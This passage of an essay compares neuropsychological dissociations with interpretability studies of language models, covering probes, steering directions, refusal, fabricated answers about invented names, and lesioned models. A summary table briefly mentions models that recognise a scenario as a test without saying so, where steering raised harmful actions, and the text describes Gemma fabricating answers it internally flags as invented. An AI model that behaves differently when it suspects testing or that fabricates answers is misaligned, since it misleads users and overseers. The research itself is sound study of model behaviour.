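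Setting such a threshold also requires enough harmless cases. Suppose we set the threshold at the highest score among $m$ independent harmless cases. It will be too low only if none of them is in the top-scoring 5% of all harmless cases, which has a probability of $0.95^m$. To keep that probability below 5%, we need at least 59 cases, and they must resemble the cases the alarm will be used on.

Basu and colleagues' 188 harmless patient messages would be enough for this if they were kept out of the probe's training. Their 12 real hazards are too few to show what share of emergencies the alarm would catch. Even if it caught all 12, its true sensitivity could plausibly be as low as 78%.

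False alarms would also be common, because only 6% of the real messages contained a hazard. Among 1,000 such messages, an alarm with 90% sensitivity and a 5% false-alarm rate would catch 54 of 60 hazards and raise 47 false alarms. Someone would have to read 101 messages to find those 54 hazards, which a clinic might well accept. The other six would be caught only if the model flagged them in its own answer.

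## Invented names a language model detects but answers questions about

In the triage study, a model's judgment of what counted as a hazard could reasonably differ from a physician's. Questions about invented things avoid this problem. Norlandia is not a real country, so a model asked for its capital should decline to name one. The chat version of Gemma 2-2B usually makes up an answer to such questions.

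Galeone and colleagues asked Gemma about 50 invented things, including Norlandia and the Zorbane molecule, and 50 real ones. From layer 5 onwards, a probe of the activations at the end of the question separated the two groups with an AUROC of 1.000 on questions it wasn't trained on. Yet when asked 100 questions about invented things, Gemma fabricated an answer about 70% of the time.

The perfect score is less impressive given that the size of a name's input vector, before the network has processed anything, was enough to tell invented from real names with 83% accuracy, perhaps because invented names break into unusual pieces. Galeone and colleagues also describe the probe's 50 inventions as clearly non-existent, whereas half of the 100 inventions were subtler, like the Treaty of Valmora, and they give no separate probe score for those. But the gap between detecting inventions and declining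 to answer still needs explaining, because in a later test Gemma declined only 40% of questions about obvious inventions.

### Two directions made from lists of words

Galeone and colleagues argue that this gap exists because the direction that detects an invented name is nearly perpendicular to the direction that makes the model refuse. They built both directions from the rows of Gemma's output matrix, where each row raises the score of one token. For each direction, they averaged the rows for one list of words and subtracted the average for another.

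| Direction | Words added | Words subtracted |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | I, Unfortunately, There, It, This | The, In, Paris, Tokyo, 1 |
| Refusal | No, cannot, doesn't, I | The, Yes, is, It |

The cosine of the angle between two directions is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are perpendicular. Here it was 0.12, an angle of about 83 degrees. Two random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions would typically have a cosine within about 0.02 of zero. The cosine was between 0.12 and 0.20 in four models from three families. Galeone and colleagues treat this small positive value as a signature of the gap between detecting and acting.

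The word lists alone could produce a value like this. Galeone and colleagues do not make the following calculation, but it needs only the table. Suppose that the vectors for different words are unrelated and equally long. "I" is on both lists of added words, so it contributes 1/5 × 1/4 = 0.05 to the product of the two directions. "The" is on both lists of subtracted words and contributes another 0.05. "It" is added in one direction and subtracted in the other, which takes 0.05 away. Dividing what is left by the lengths of the two directions gives:

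$$\cos = \frac{0.05}{\sqrt{10/25}\times\sqrt{8/16}} \approx 0.11$$

Real word vectors are related and differ in length, so the close match with 0.12 is partly luck. But the researchers used the same lists for every model, which could explain why the value was similar across models. The cosine was almost identical before and after Gemma's chat training (0.1197 and 0.1200). Galeone and colleagues conclude that the gap comes from pretraining, but the result may show only that chat training barely changed the output matrix.

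The "detection" direction is also an odd detector, since it consists of words that Gemma might write. The researchers built a second one by subtracting the average activations for real things from those for invented things. Its cosine was −0.06 with the refusal direction and only 0.11 with the first detection direction, although both detection directions identified inventions almost perfectly. Two good detectors can therefore be nearly perpendicular, so there is no single detection direction to compare with the refusal direction. Galeone and colleagues accept this and conclude that the cosine cannot predict whether a behaviour can be steered.

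The title *Perfect Detection, Failed Control* also overstates the failure. Adding the word-list detection direction to Gemma's last six layers reduced fabrication from about 70% to about 40%, and Gemma still answered all 50 questions about real things. The direction averaged from activations did fail, and made refusals rarer. An autoencoder feature responded to 88% of invented things and no real ones, but amplifying it had no effect on refusals, even at 50 times its normal strength.

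### A choice of format that one direction controls

Galeone and colleagues contrast this with a case where one direction both detects and controls a behavior. When asked for data in JSON, a common format that starts with a curly bracket, Gemma always put three backticks before the bracket to mark the data as code, but it never did so when told not to. The researchers subtracted the output row for the backticks from the row for the bracket. The resulting direction distinguished the two conditions, and adding it in the last six layers removed the backticks from every answer. None of 100 random directions did this.

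One direction predictably did both jobs, because the behaviour was a choice between two tokens and the direction was the difference between those tokens' output vectors. Near the end of the network, reading that direction amounts to checking which token the model is about to write.

The comparison with invented names is also uneven. The researchers used the same vector to detect and to control the format, so the cosine was bound to be 1. When they built a separate format detector by averaging activations, it was nearly perpendicular to the direction that controlled the format, as with invented names. The angle therefore did not distinguish the behaviour they could control fully from the one they could control only partly.

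One direction can also do both jobs in less trivial cases, such as the refusal of harmful requests.

### Turning the direction by 15 degrees

To bridge the gap, Galeone and colleagues rotated the detection direction towards the refusal direction. If $d_{\perp}$ is the part of the refusal direction at right angles to the detection direction, rescaled to length 1, the rotated direction is:

$$d_{\text{rot}} = \cos\theta\; d_{\text{det}} + \sin\theta\; d_{\perp}$$

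They tried several angles in a small pilot, chose 15 degrees, and tested it on new questions. The table gives the share of questions about invented things that Gemma refused to answer.

| Test | Questions | No steering | Detection direction | Rotated by 15° |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot | 20 | 60% | 85% | 90% |
| New questions, obvious inventions | 30 | 40% | Not tested | 73% |
| New questions, subtle inventions | 30 | 13% | Not tested | 60% |

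The improvement on subtle inventions is large, and Gemma wrongly refused only one of 55 questions about real things. But the test doesn't show that the rotation helped, because the researchers didn't try the original detection direction on the same questions. In the pilot, the two differed by a single question. Even a rotation of 90 degrees, which removed the detection direction entirely, gave 80%. Galeone and colleagues say the pilot was too small to tell the angles apart, but they still present the rotation as a partial fix.

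### Whether Llama completes a double dissociation

Llama 3.2-1B refused to answer every question about an invented thing, although its two word-list directions were also nearly perpendicular, with a cosine of 0.20. Galeone and colleagues infer that its refusals do not depend on the detection direction. If they are right, the two models form a double dissociation, because Gemma detects invented names without refusing to answer and Llama's refusals do not come from detection.

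For a double dissociation, however, Llama would have to act correctly without detecting which names are invented. It answers questions about real things and refuses questions about invented ones, so it must be telling them apart somehow, as the researchers acknowledge. Llama therefore resembles a healthy control more than a second patient with the opposite deficit.

Another of their results makes a separate route less likely. They subtracted the rotated direction, which has a cosine of 0.97 with the detection direction, from Llama's activations. Llama then fabricated answers to 12 of 15 questions about invented things, while its answers about 15 real things were unaffected. Its refusals therefore seem sensitive to something close to the detection direction. However, the rotated direction is made of cautious opening words, so subtracting it might just make those words less likely.

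*Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026) comes closer to separating the two abilities. Small models trained to recognize fabricated claims became almost perfect at it, but they behaved only slightly better when trying to persuade. Penalizing misaligned tactics during training reduced those tactics without significantly improving the models' ability to recognize fabrications. This second result is weaker evidence of a separation, because a change in recognition that isn't significant may still be real.

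### Why a right angle proves little

A model could use a signal perfectly even if the direction that best reads it is almost perpendicular to the direction along which it varies. Suppose that $s$ is a signal that a name is invented, $n$ is unrelated noise, and two of the model's activations are:

$$x_1 = s + n \qquad x_2 = 0.1\,n$$

Then $x_1 - 10x_2 = s$, so a probe with weights (1, −10) recovers the signal exactly. But changing $s$ changes only $x_1$, so the signal's direction is (1, 0). The angle between that direction and the probe's is 84 degrees (cosine $1/\sqrt{101}$, or about 0.10). The probe gives its largest weight to $x_2$, which contains no signal, because $x_2$ lets it cancel the noise in $x_1$.

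This is a variation on an example by Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013), in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*. They were worried about researchers who train a classifier on brain recordings and assume that the sensors with the largest weights are closest to the source of the signal. One of those sensors may be picking up only the patient's heartbeat, and a surgeon who relied on the weights could cut in the wrong place. They call the weights $w$ a filter and the direction along which the signal appears a pattern, $a$. If $\Sigma$ is the covariance of the measurements, then for a single signal:

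$$a \propto \Sigma w$$

The two directions coincide if the measurements are uncorrelated and equally variable, which is rarely true of brain recordings or a model's activations.

In the example, a later layer that computed $x_1 - 10x_2$ would use $s$ perfectly. It could write its result in any other direction, including one that raises the score of "Unfortunately". A network's layers constantly convert patterns this way, so a right angle between a detector and an output direction does not show that they are disconnected.

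The layer where researchers add a direction also matters. If the conversion happens in the middle of the network, a detection signal added to the last six layers comes too late for most of that conversion. Directions made of output words would still work there because they need little further processing, which could help explain why only such directions reduced fabrication in Gemma.

Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, tested the difference between reading and steering more carefully. They used three models with 8 to 12 billion parameters and two concepts, truthfulness and sentiment. For each, they computed the difference $\Delta\mu$ between the average activations with and without the concept, and the covariance $\Sigma_W$ of the activations within each group. They then varied $\lambda$ in:

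$$w_\lambda \propto (\Sigma_W + \lambda I)^{-1}\Delta\mu$$

A small $\lambda$ gives a direction that cancels noise, like the probe in the example, while a very large $\lambda$ gives the plain difference $\Delta\mu$. The researchers compared the directions at steering strengths that had the same side effect on unrelated text, so that none could do better just by disturbing the model more.

In all six combinations of model and concept, the best direction for reading differed from the best direction for steering. The best probes had AUROCs of 0.96 to 0.98, compared with 0.60 to 0.89 for $\Delta\mu$, but the directions that steered best were closer to $\Delta\mu$. This is good evidence that researchers shouldn't reuse a probe for steering without testing it.

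This result does not show that a wide angle means failed control. Near the best setting for reading, the directions had cosines of only 0.25 to 0.46 with $\Delta\mu$, yet they steered between 21% and 100% as strongly as $\Delta\mu$. A prediction based on the cosine and the permitted strength closely followed the rise and fall of steering along each series of directions. But it underestimated many of the effects in Gemma and for sentiment, so the directions still had to be tested.

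### Features that respond to a word and features that produce it

A similar distinction applies to the features of a sparse autoencoder. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, call a feature an input feature if the words that activate it match the words it is associated with in the output matrix. They call a feature an output feature if amplifying it makes the model more likely to write the words it is associated with in that matrix. They sampled 100 features from each layer of two Gemma 2 models. Input features were mostly in the first half of the network and output features in the last third, and few features were both.

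One feature in layer 8 responded to the word "primary". Amplifying it moderately did almost nothing, but amplifying it strongly made the model repeat "school", as if continuing from "primary". A feature in layer 22 had no such link to its input, but amplifying it produced a fluent sentence about a girl's hair.

Researchers usually choose features by what activates them, so they may choose many that steer poorly. Arad and colleagues kept only features with a strong effect on the output, and report a nearly threefold improvement over an earlier team's scores on a benchmark with 500 concepts. Compared with their own results without this selection, the improvement was about 1.9 times in one layer and 1.2 times in another. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) also found that the features most strongly correlated with a behaviour are not the best set for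 steering it.

Galeone and colleagues chose their autoencoder feature because it responded to invented names, so its failure to produce refusals may be due more to that feature than to Gemma. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) had already produced refusals in the same model with a different feature. They looked for features that responded to films, songs, cities and basketball players unknown to Gemma. Amplifying the best one made Gemma refuse nearly all of 100 questions about unknown names. Preventing the model from writing in that feature's direction made refusals much rarer.

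Che and Li (2026), in *Does the Model Use the Feature?*, repeated the steering on 400 questions about unknown names, and the share that Gemma declined to answer rose from 33% to 79%. But this steering pushed the feature far beyond any value it reached on ordinary questions. When they set the feature to a high but natural value at the name, refusals rose by only 1.5 percentage points, which was not significant. The feature can therefore control whether Gemma declines without being what Gemma normally relies on to decide.

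They then paired questions about known names with questions about unknown names and swapped the model's internal values within each pair. The table gives the effect of each swap as a share of the normal difference in refusals between the two kinds of question. The averaged directions are the average activations for unknown names minus those for known names.

| What they exchanged | Unknown value put into a known-name question | Known value put into an unknown-name question |
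|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, single feature | 12% | 7% |
| Gemma 2 2B, averaged direction | 27% | 61% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, averaged direction | 89% | 7% |

The averaged direction in Gemma is the same kind of detector that backfired for Galeone and colleagues in the same model. Che and Li read and changed it at the name in layer 15, where removing the "unknown" value eliminated most of the difference in refusals. Gemma's refusals therefore seem to depend partly on whether it recognizes a name. In Llama, the "unknown" value was nearly enough to cause refusals but hardly necessary for them. Other parts of the network may have carried the same information, as may also have happened when researchers silenced one area of a monkey's brain.

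### Getting a model to say it doesn't know

The data used to build a direction also affect how well it steers. Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa (2026), in *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models*, wrote 64 pairs of questions that differed only in the name, such as who wrote *Pride and Prejudice* and who wrote the fictional *Starlight Reverie*. They averaged the difference in activations between the paired questions and added it to Qwen3-4B's activations. The model then declined more questions about fictional things, and it declined fewer when they subtracted the average instead. Directions built from unmatched sets of questions had smaller effects. Galeone and colleagues suspected that their own averaged direction had picked up differences in how the questions were worded, so closer matching might have helped them.

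Steering worked mainly in Qwen's middle layers, which fits the idea that steering in the last layers comes too late to work. But in some layers it also made the model decline questions it could have answered, so a useful method has to be more selective.

Sadeghi and Becker tested selectivity with 4,000 factual questions. Each model answered once and then five more times with some randomness. They called a wrong answer confident if the model repeated it in at least four of the five samples, and uncertain if it did so in at most two, provided that none of its answers was right. They then steered each model towards "unknown", using the difference in average activations between questions it never got right and questions it got right at least once. These are the increases in the share of questions the models declined, in percentage points:

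| Model | Uncertain errors | Uncertain errors, random direction | Confident errors | Right answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 44 | 7 | 5 | 7 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 30 | 9 | 4 | 3 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 18 | 1 | 2 | 1 |

Steering replaced many inconsistent wrong answers with "I don't know" responses, while losing fairly few right answers. It barely affected consistent errors, which are the hardest for a user to catch by asking again.

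The probe direction for this concept steered Qwen and Gemma about as well as the difference in averages did, and Llama somewhat less well. But the models had declined most of the questions they never got right, so the "unknown" direction partly represented the decision to decline, not just a lack of knowledge. This weakens the apparent evidence that detection gives control here. *Dr. No* (2026) selected autoencoder features for whether a question could be answered. Steering with them helped small models decline unanswerable problems, though it helped less on questions that required combining several retrieved facts.

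Researchers can also use one direction to detect and another to steer. Galeone and colleagues used the detection signal from a single layer to decide when to intervene, but none of their nine versions improved on the unsteered model. Sadeghi and Becker had more success by steering only when a probe flagged the question. They compared this with weaker steering on every question, set so that both methods lost the same number of right answers. The share of uncertain errors that Qwen declined rose by 25 points with the probe and 12 with the weaker steering, but the probe's advantage was only 4 points in Llama and 2 in Gemma.

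## What the cases have in common and where they differ

In each of the ten cases, a person, an animal or a model carries some information, but at least one response that should depend on it doesn't seem to. The table groups the cases by which response is missing.

| Case | Information | Evidence for it | What works and what fails | Did researchers alter it? | Strongest rival explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
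| *Action without report* | | | | | |
| Blindsight | Where a target is or how it moves | Forced choice | Guessing works; saying "I see it" fails | No | Faint sight and a cautious criterion |
| D.F. | Width of a block | Her grip | Grasping works; showing the width fails | No | The two tasks need different spatial information |
| Anosognosia | One's own paralysis | Grip, choice of tasks or hesitation, in some patients | Some behaviour allows for the paralysis; admitting it fails | No | Habit, or a topic made sensitive by arguments |
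| Claude's routine writing | Language or line length of a text | Fluent continuation, well-placed line breaks | Writing survives a swap of the concept; naming follows the swap | Yes | The model could still attend to the original text |
| Unmentioned tests | That a scenario is a test | Descriptions of activations | The model behaves well but doesn't mention a test | Yes, and harmful actions rose in some tests | General disruption of the model |
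| *Report without action* | | | | | |
| Gemma's trivia errors | That its answer is wrong | Its own verdict | It changes nearly all the errors it flags, mostly to other wrong answers | Yes, but only to test detection | It doesn't know the right answer |
| *Decodable signal whose use is unproven or disputed* | | | | | |
| Error-related negativity | A mistaken key press | Scalp voltage | People often correct the error; the signal rarely predicts accuracy on the next trial | No, though brain damage sometimes removed it | The signal is part of cancelling the movement |
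| Monkey area LIP | The coming choice | Firing of neurons | Monkeys choose almost as accurately without it | Yes | Other neurons take over |
| Medical triage | A hazard in a message | A probe | The probe catches most hazards; the answers flag 45% to 73% | Yes, with little success | The model and the physicians count different things as hazards |
| Invented names | That a name is invented | A probe | The probe is perfect; Gemma usually answers anyway | Yes, with mixed success | Researchers steered with a poorly chosen direction |

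Only one of the five model cases, Gemma's, is report without action, which is what people usually mean when they say that someone knew better. Even there, Gemma mostly lacked a better answer. The accountant EVR and the healthy people who could state a rule they had neglected are closer to the everyday idea, but none of the model cases closely resembles them.

Researchers altered the signal in all five model cases and in the monkeys, but in none of the four human cases. The human evidence therefore comes mostly from comparing one task with another, a method with well-known limits.

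### What a dissociation can prove

A person with a damaged knee may walk normally but be unable to run, because running demands more of the knee. *Double Dissociations Emerge in a Flat Attractor Network* (Malharin, Mancini and Magnuson, 2024) points out that this doesn't show that walking can do without the knee. Several of the single dissociations in the table could have the same explanation. For instance, avoiding a location may need a stronger signal than naming it, and declining to answer may need a stronger signal than a probe does.

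A double dissociation is supposed to rule this out, but some apparent ones don't. Suppose that two tasks depend on a single resource, and that $r$ is the share of it that a patient has left. Let the scores on the tasks be:

$$f_1(r) = r \qquad f_2(r) = 3r^2 - 2r^3$$

Two patients can appear to have opposite deficits on tasks that depend on the same resource. A patient with 80% of the resource scores 80% on the first task and 90% on the second, while a patient with 30% scores 30% and 22%, so each does better on a different task. Bullinaria, in *Connectionist Neuropsychology*, calls this a resource artefact.

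If both tasks depend on a single resource, and more of it never makes anyone worse, the patient with more of it will do at least as well as the other on both tasks. We can therefore rule out a single resource only if each patient beats the other on one task. Brenda Milner's surgical patients meet this condition, since the left temporal group was better at word fluency and the left frontal group was better at recall.

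Ruling out a single resource still doesn't establish two separate systems. According to Bullinaria, the neuropsychologist Tim Shallice listed several kinds of system in 1988 that can produce dissociations, even double ones, without a module for each task. One is a map, such as V1, whose parts do the same job for different places in a scene. Damage to one part can blind a person to the upper right, while damage to another can blind someone else to the lower right, so each patient can see where the other can't. Dunn and Kirsner also showed in 1988 that researchers can't generally infer separate modules from a double dissociation.

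In *Double Dissociation*, the philosopher Martin Davies defends a weaker version of the inference. He argues that separate modules can be the best explanation of a double dissociation without being the only possible one. The conclusion then depends on which rival explanations researchers have thought of, and they have found new ones by simulating networks. The cognitive scientist Nick Chater concludes that double dissociation isn't a generally reliable way to reveal the structure of the mind, so researchers have to judge each case individually, along with other evidence.

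### One network with opposite deficits

In 1988, Shallice wrote that nobody had yet shown a strong double dissociation from two lesions in a properly distributed network. The best-known challenge was *Double Dissociation Without Modularity* (Plaut, 1995), which analysed a network that Plaut and Shallice had built to imitate deep dyslexia. People with this reading disorder make errors of meaning, such as reading "forest" as "tree".

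The network learned to read 40 short words, half concrete, like "tart" and "rope", and half abstract, like "tact" and "role". It had 32 units for letters, 98 for features of meaning and 61 for speech sounds, with groups of ten units between them. Another ten "clean-up" units exchanged signals with the meaning units. If the letters produced only roughly the right meaning, the clean-up units pulled it towards the exact meaning of a known word.

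The researchers then removed connections at random. The table compares the effects of two kinds of damage, each averaged over 50 lesions, with the scores of two real patients.

| Reader | Concrete words read correctly | Abstract words read correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Patient P.W. | 67% | 13% |
| Network without 20% of the connections from the letters | 53% | 25% |
| Patient C.A.V. | 36% | 55% |
| Network without 70% of the connections to the clean-up units | 28% | 43% |

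The pair of patients and the pair of lesions both pass the test for ruling out a single resource, but the network has no separate part for concrete or abstract words. The difference arises because concrete words have more features of meaning, so they engage the clean-up units more strongly, and those units can repair errors caused by weak input from the letters. Abstract words get less of this help and depend more on the direct route. Severe damage to the clean-up connections therefore hurts concrete words more, though mild damage affects both about equally.

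Bullinaria accepts the result but thinks the dispute is mostly about the word "module". The two damaged places do contribute differently to the two kinds of word, so one could call them modules of a sort. That seems right, and it suggests a modest reading of double dissociations, as evidence that two tasks rely on some parts of a system to different degrees. Someone who saw only the patients' scores might have guessed that the brain stores concrete and abstract words separately, but that guess would have been wrong for this network.

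Malharin and colleagues damaged a simpler network in which letters connected directly to meanings. They trained ten versions on 80 words and made ten copies of each, giving 100 simulated patients. They then removed between 10% and 80% of the connections from letters to meanings. Most patients became worse at abstract words, but at every level of damage a few became worse at concrete ones. Removing connections among the meaning units produced a disadvantage only for concrete words.

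The opposite deficits produced by damaging one set of connections are weaker evidence than they seem. Malharin and colleagues counted any simulated patient with a larger error for one kind of word, and random damage to 100 networks will nearly always leave a few with the less common deficit. Bullinaria also found that many double dissociations in small networks disappear in larger ones, where no single unit matters much.

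But neuropsychologists face the same danger when they pick out striking patients. Plaut found that lesions of equal size in the same network could have quite different effects, which makes it risky to build a theory on one person. Lambon Ralph, Patterson and Plaut (2011), in *Finite case series or infinite single-case studies?*, recommend testing a series of patients, so that researchers can check whether a difference exceeds the ordinary variation between them. In one study they describe, researchers looked for patients with Broca's aphasia who formed the past tense of irregular verbs better than that of regular ones, and found only 10 among 50. The risk of relying on one person also applies to research on blindsight and grasping, where much of the evidence comes from G.Y. and D.F. respectively.

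### Whether detecting and acting are separate faculties

Llama doesn't have the opposite deficit to Gemma's, because it must tell invented names from real ones somehow. Galeone and colleagues, however, treated the two models as a double dissociation and concluded that detecting an invented name and acting on it are "independent faculties".

A model can't act correctly without detecting, if "detecting" only means that an observer can decode the information from its activations. Suppose a model refuses questions about invented names and answers questions about real ones. Where its answers diverge, its activations must differ too, because it computes the next word from them. Some classifier, though perhaps not a simple one, could therefore read the difference. A model can detect without acting, but that is a single dissociation, with all the weaknesses of the knee example.

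Gemma and Llama are also a poor pair to compare. Different companies trained them, and neither is damaged, so they are more like two people with different schooling than two patients with different lesions. A third model, Qwen 2.5 1.5B, refused about 40% of the questions about invented names, so the models seem to differ in degree. The case for separate faculties would be stronger if researchers could remove one and leave the other intact.

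Double dissociations between parts of a single model are possible and more informative than single ones. Researchers came close to finding one between Claude's J-space and the rest of its activations, and another between layers of the object-counting image models. Given Plaut's work, even these results are best read as evidence that a model has specialized parts, not that it has separate parts for knowledge and action.

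### Language models with artificial aphasia

If language models organize language much as brains do, damaging them should produce errors like those of people with aphasia. The best evidence that it does comes from Yang, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Lesioned Multimodal Language Models Reproduce Aphasic Picture-Naming Patterns*. They added random noise to one layer's weights at a time in LLaVA 1.6, a model that answers questions about pictures, and left its image processor intact. The model then named pictures from a standard aphasia test.

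The researchers sorted the model's responses into seven categories, including right answers, errors of meaning ("moth" for "butterfly") and real words that sound similar ("buttercup"). For each of 278 stroke patients, they then looked for a way to damage the model that reproduced the patient's results, within the variation expected when someone takes the test twice. They found a match in all seven categories for 79.5% of the patients and in at least six for 97.8%. Some matches would occur by chance in a search of 4,000 combinations of layer, noise level and amount of damage, but simulated baselines indicated that chance alone did not explain the results. The main mismatch was in similar-sounding words, which the model produced too rarely.

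A model can match a patient's error totals while failing on different pictures. In *Where Language Models Fail Like Aphasic Patients*, Yang, Newman-Norlund and colleagues (2026) therefore compared the same model with 88 patients picture by picture, now using eight error categories. They predicted that the model wouldn't reproduce errors of sound, because it builds words from pieces of spelling and has no system for producing speech. The correlation between the model's errors and the patients' was not significant for similar-sounding real words (0.11) or for invented words unlike the target (0.08). It ranged from 0.32 to 0.50 for the other six categories.

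This is a good use of the comparison because the researchers predicted a difference from something the model is known to lack. But the results don't cleanly separate errors of meaning from errors of sound. The confidence interval for errors of meaning (0.17 to 0.46) overlaps the one for similar-sounding words (−0.04 to 0.26). Invented words that sound like the target are also errors of sound, yet they correlated at about 0.35. Even the highest correlation, 0.50, leaves about three quarters of the variation between pictures unexplained. Leaving aside failures to answer, the patients' most common kind of error on a picture never matched the model's.

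The resemblance gets weaker when models write more than one word. In *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models*, Roll, Kries and colleagues (2026) set weights to zero in five models with about a billion parameters each and had another model check the outputs for symptoms of aphasia. They compared the results with 6,000 samples of human speech, five sixths of them from people with aphasia.

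| Symptom | Damaged models | Human samples |
|---|---|---|
| Repetition loops | 43.4% | 10.9% |
| Unclear meaning | 14.4% | 45.2% |
| Trouble finding words | 0.3% | 22.2% |

The models showed every symptom the test covered, but in different proportions and combinations from the human samples. Experts labelled a smaller set, in which 50 of 306 human samples and none of the 255 model samples fitted a classical aphasia syndrome. Some of the difference comes from the method, because the models always output the most likely next word, which encourages loops. Still, Roll and colleagues conclude that human syndromes depend heavily on how the brain learns and processes language, and wouldn't arise in just any damaged language system.

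*Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* shows how a convincing imitation of a patient can mislead. The researchers searched 11 models for attention heads that, when switched off, made the model's story or instructions resemble aphasic speech, as judged by a classifier. Each attempt targeted either the broken sentences of Broca's aphasia or the fluent but empty speech of Wernicke's aphasia, and 54 of 66 succeeded. But when the lesions (the sets of switched-off heads) for the two types were compared, a median of 54% of the heads in the smaller lesion were also in the larger one. The damaged models also showed the intended type in only 1 of 184 answers to other prompts, whereas a person with Broca's aphasia has it whatever they are talking about.

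The researchers then tried to reverse the damage by removing the direction for the relevant type of aphasia from the activations. In 53 of 54 cases the answer no longer looked like the intended type of aphasia, but 52 of those answers were scrambled text. Removing random directions eliminated the symptom almost as often. The disappearance of a symptom is therefore poor evidence that an intervention has restored the underlying ability, and the same applies when steering reduces a model's wrong answers.

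The studies disagree partly because they damaged their models in different ways, such as adding noise, zeroing weights or silencing attention heads. Guest, Caso and Cooper (2020) note that researchers have often assumed that such methods affect behaviour in the same way, while others have built theories on the differences. Similar error rates in picture naming don't justify diagnosing a model with a clinical disorder. Roll and colleagues warn that clinical names for a model's failures can lead people to mistake those failures for a medical or mental condition.

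### How the brains and the models differ

G.Y., D.F. and people with anosognosia lost abilities they once had, so it makes sense to ask what broke. Gemma and Qwen have no such damage. They learned to predict text and then to give answers that people or other models rated highly, and there is no guarantee that such training makes a model act on every difference its activations contain. This weakens the comparison with patients more than the comparison with the monkeys or with healthy people who press the wrong key, because their brains were also intact and still contained signals with no obvious effect on the response.

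The anatomy is also different. D.F.'s accident destroyed part of one visual pathway and largely spared another, both of them shaped by evolution. A language model has no equivalent pathways to cut, because all its layers share one residual stream, where later layers can usually still reach what an early one wrote. A model may therefore ignore a signal because its later layers never learned to use it, rather than because a connection is broken. This weakens explanations borrowed from neurology, but it is encouraging for engineers, since training can sometimes teach a model to use the signal, as it taught the compressed models to state their own number of bits.

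A patient who says "I see nothing" is describing an experience, and doctors have some reason to believe it. A model's statement about itself is generated text, and so is everything else a chatbot does unless it has tools. Without tools, its reports and actions are both writing tasks, such as identifying a text as Spanish and continuing it in Spanish, so a gap between them is weak evidence about awareness. But the methods for dealing with biased answers also work well for models. Signal detection theory applies to any system that answers yes or no, whether it is biased towards "no" like G.Y. or towards "yes" like Gemma.

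The most useful difference is that researchers can intervene on a model more precisely than an injury damages a brain. Accidents and strokes aren't confined to the region a researcher wants to study, and D.F.'s injury reached the parietal lobe as well as the ventral stream. In a model, researchers can change one direction, compare the effect with that of a random direction, restore the original and repeat the test on an identical copy. These controls, which are impossible with a patient, make the comparison useful for testing ideas from neuropsychology, but they don't let researchers apply the results to the brain. Exact edits can also mislead, as when a feature made Gemma decline to answer only at strengths that ordinary questions never produced.

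### Arguments for and against the analogy

The analogy has led researchers to run experiments they might not otherwise have run. When Claude was given the exclusion task, which G.Y. had failed, the results showed an effect that a test of naming alone would have missed. The second-order account of human confidence led Kumaran and colleagues to look for a separate signal in Gemma, which they found at the line break after the model's answer.

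The analogy is useful as a source of ideas for experiments, and the two experiments here produced results that researchers could check by changing the model. But a good source of ideas needn't be a good explanation. Both experiments would be just as informative if brains and models had nothing in common, and the second owes more to research on healthy people than to research on patients. The analogy has also suggested tests that taught researchers little, such as showing compressed models their own text in place of a patient's video.

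The main argument against the analogy is that it suggests someone inside the model knows the truth and fails to act on it. Basu and colleagues described their triage model this way, although it was the physicians labelling the cases who knew which were hazards. This image also favours steering as the repair, since steering would release the trapped knowledge. Simpler changes, such as telling a model how serious a missed emergency is, can then get less attention.

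Defenders can answer that neuropsychology doesn't assume such a knower either. Researchers have argued for decades about whether G.Y. was merely cautious, and the monkey experiments show that a signal can predict a choice without producing it. An engineer thinking of LIP rather than EVR would first ask whether anything in the network uses the signal. But this defence works only for people who know the disputes as well as the names. Fukui, for example, applied the term anosodiaphoria to AI agents whose notes identified none of the planted contradictions.
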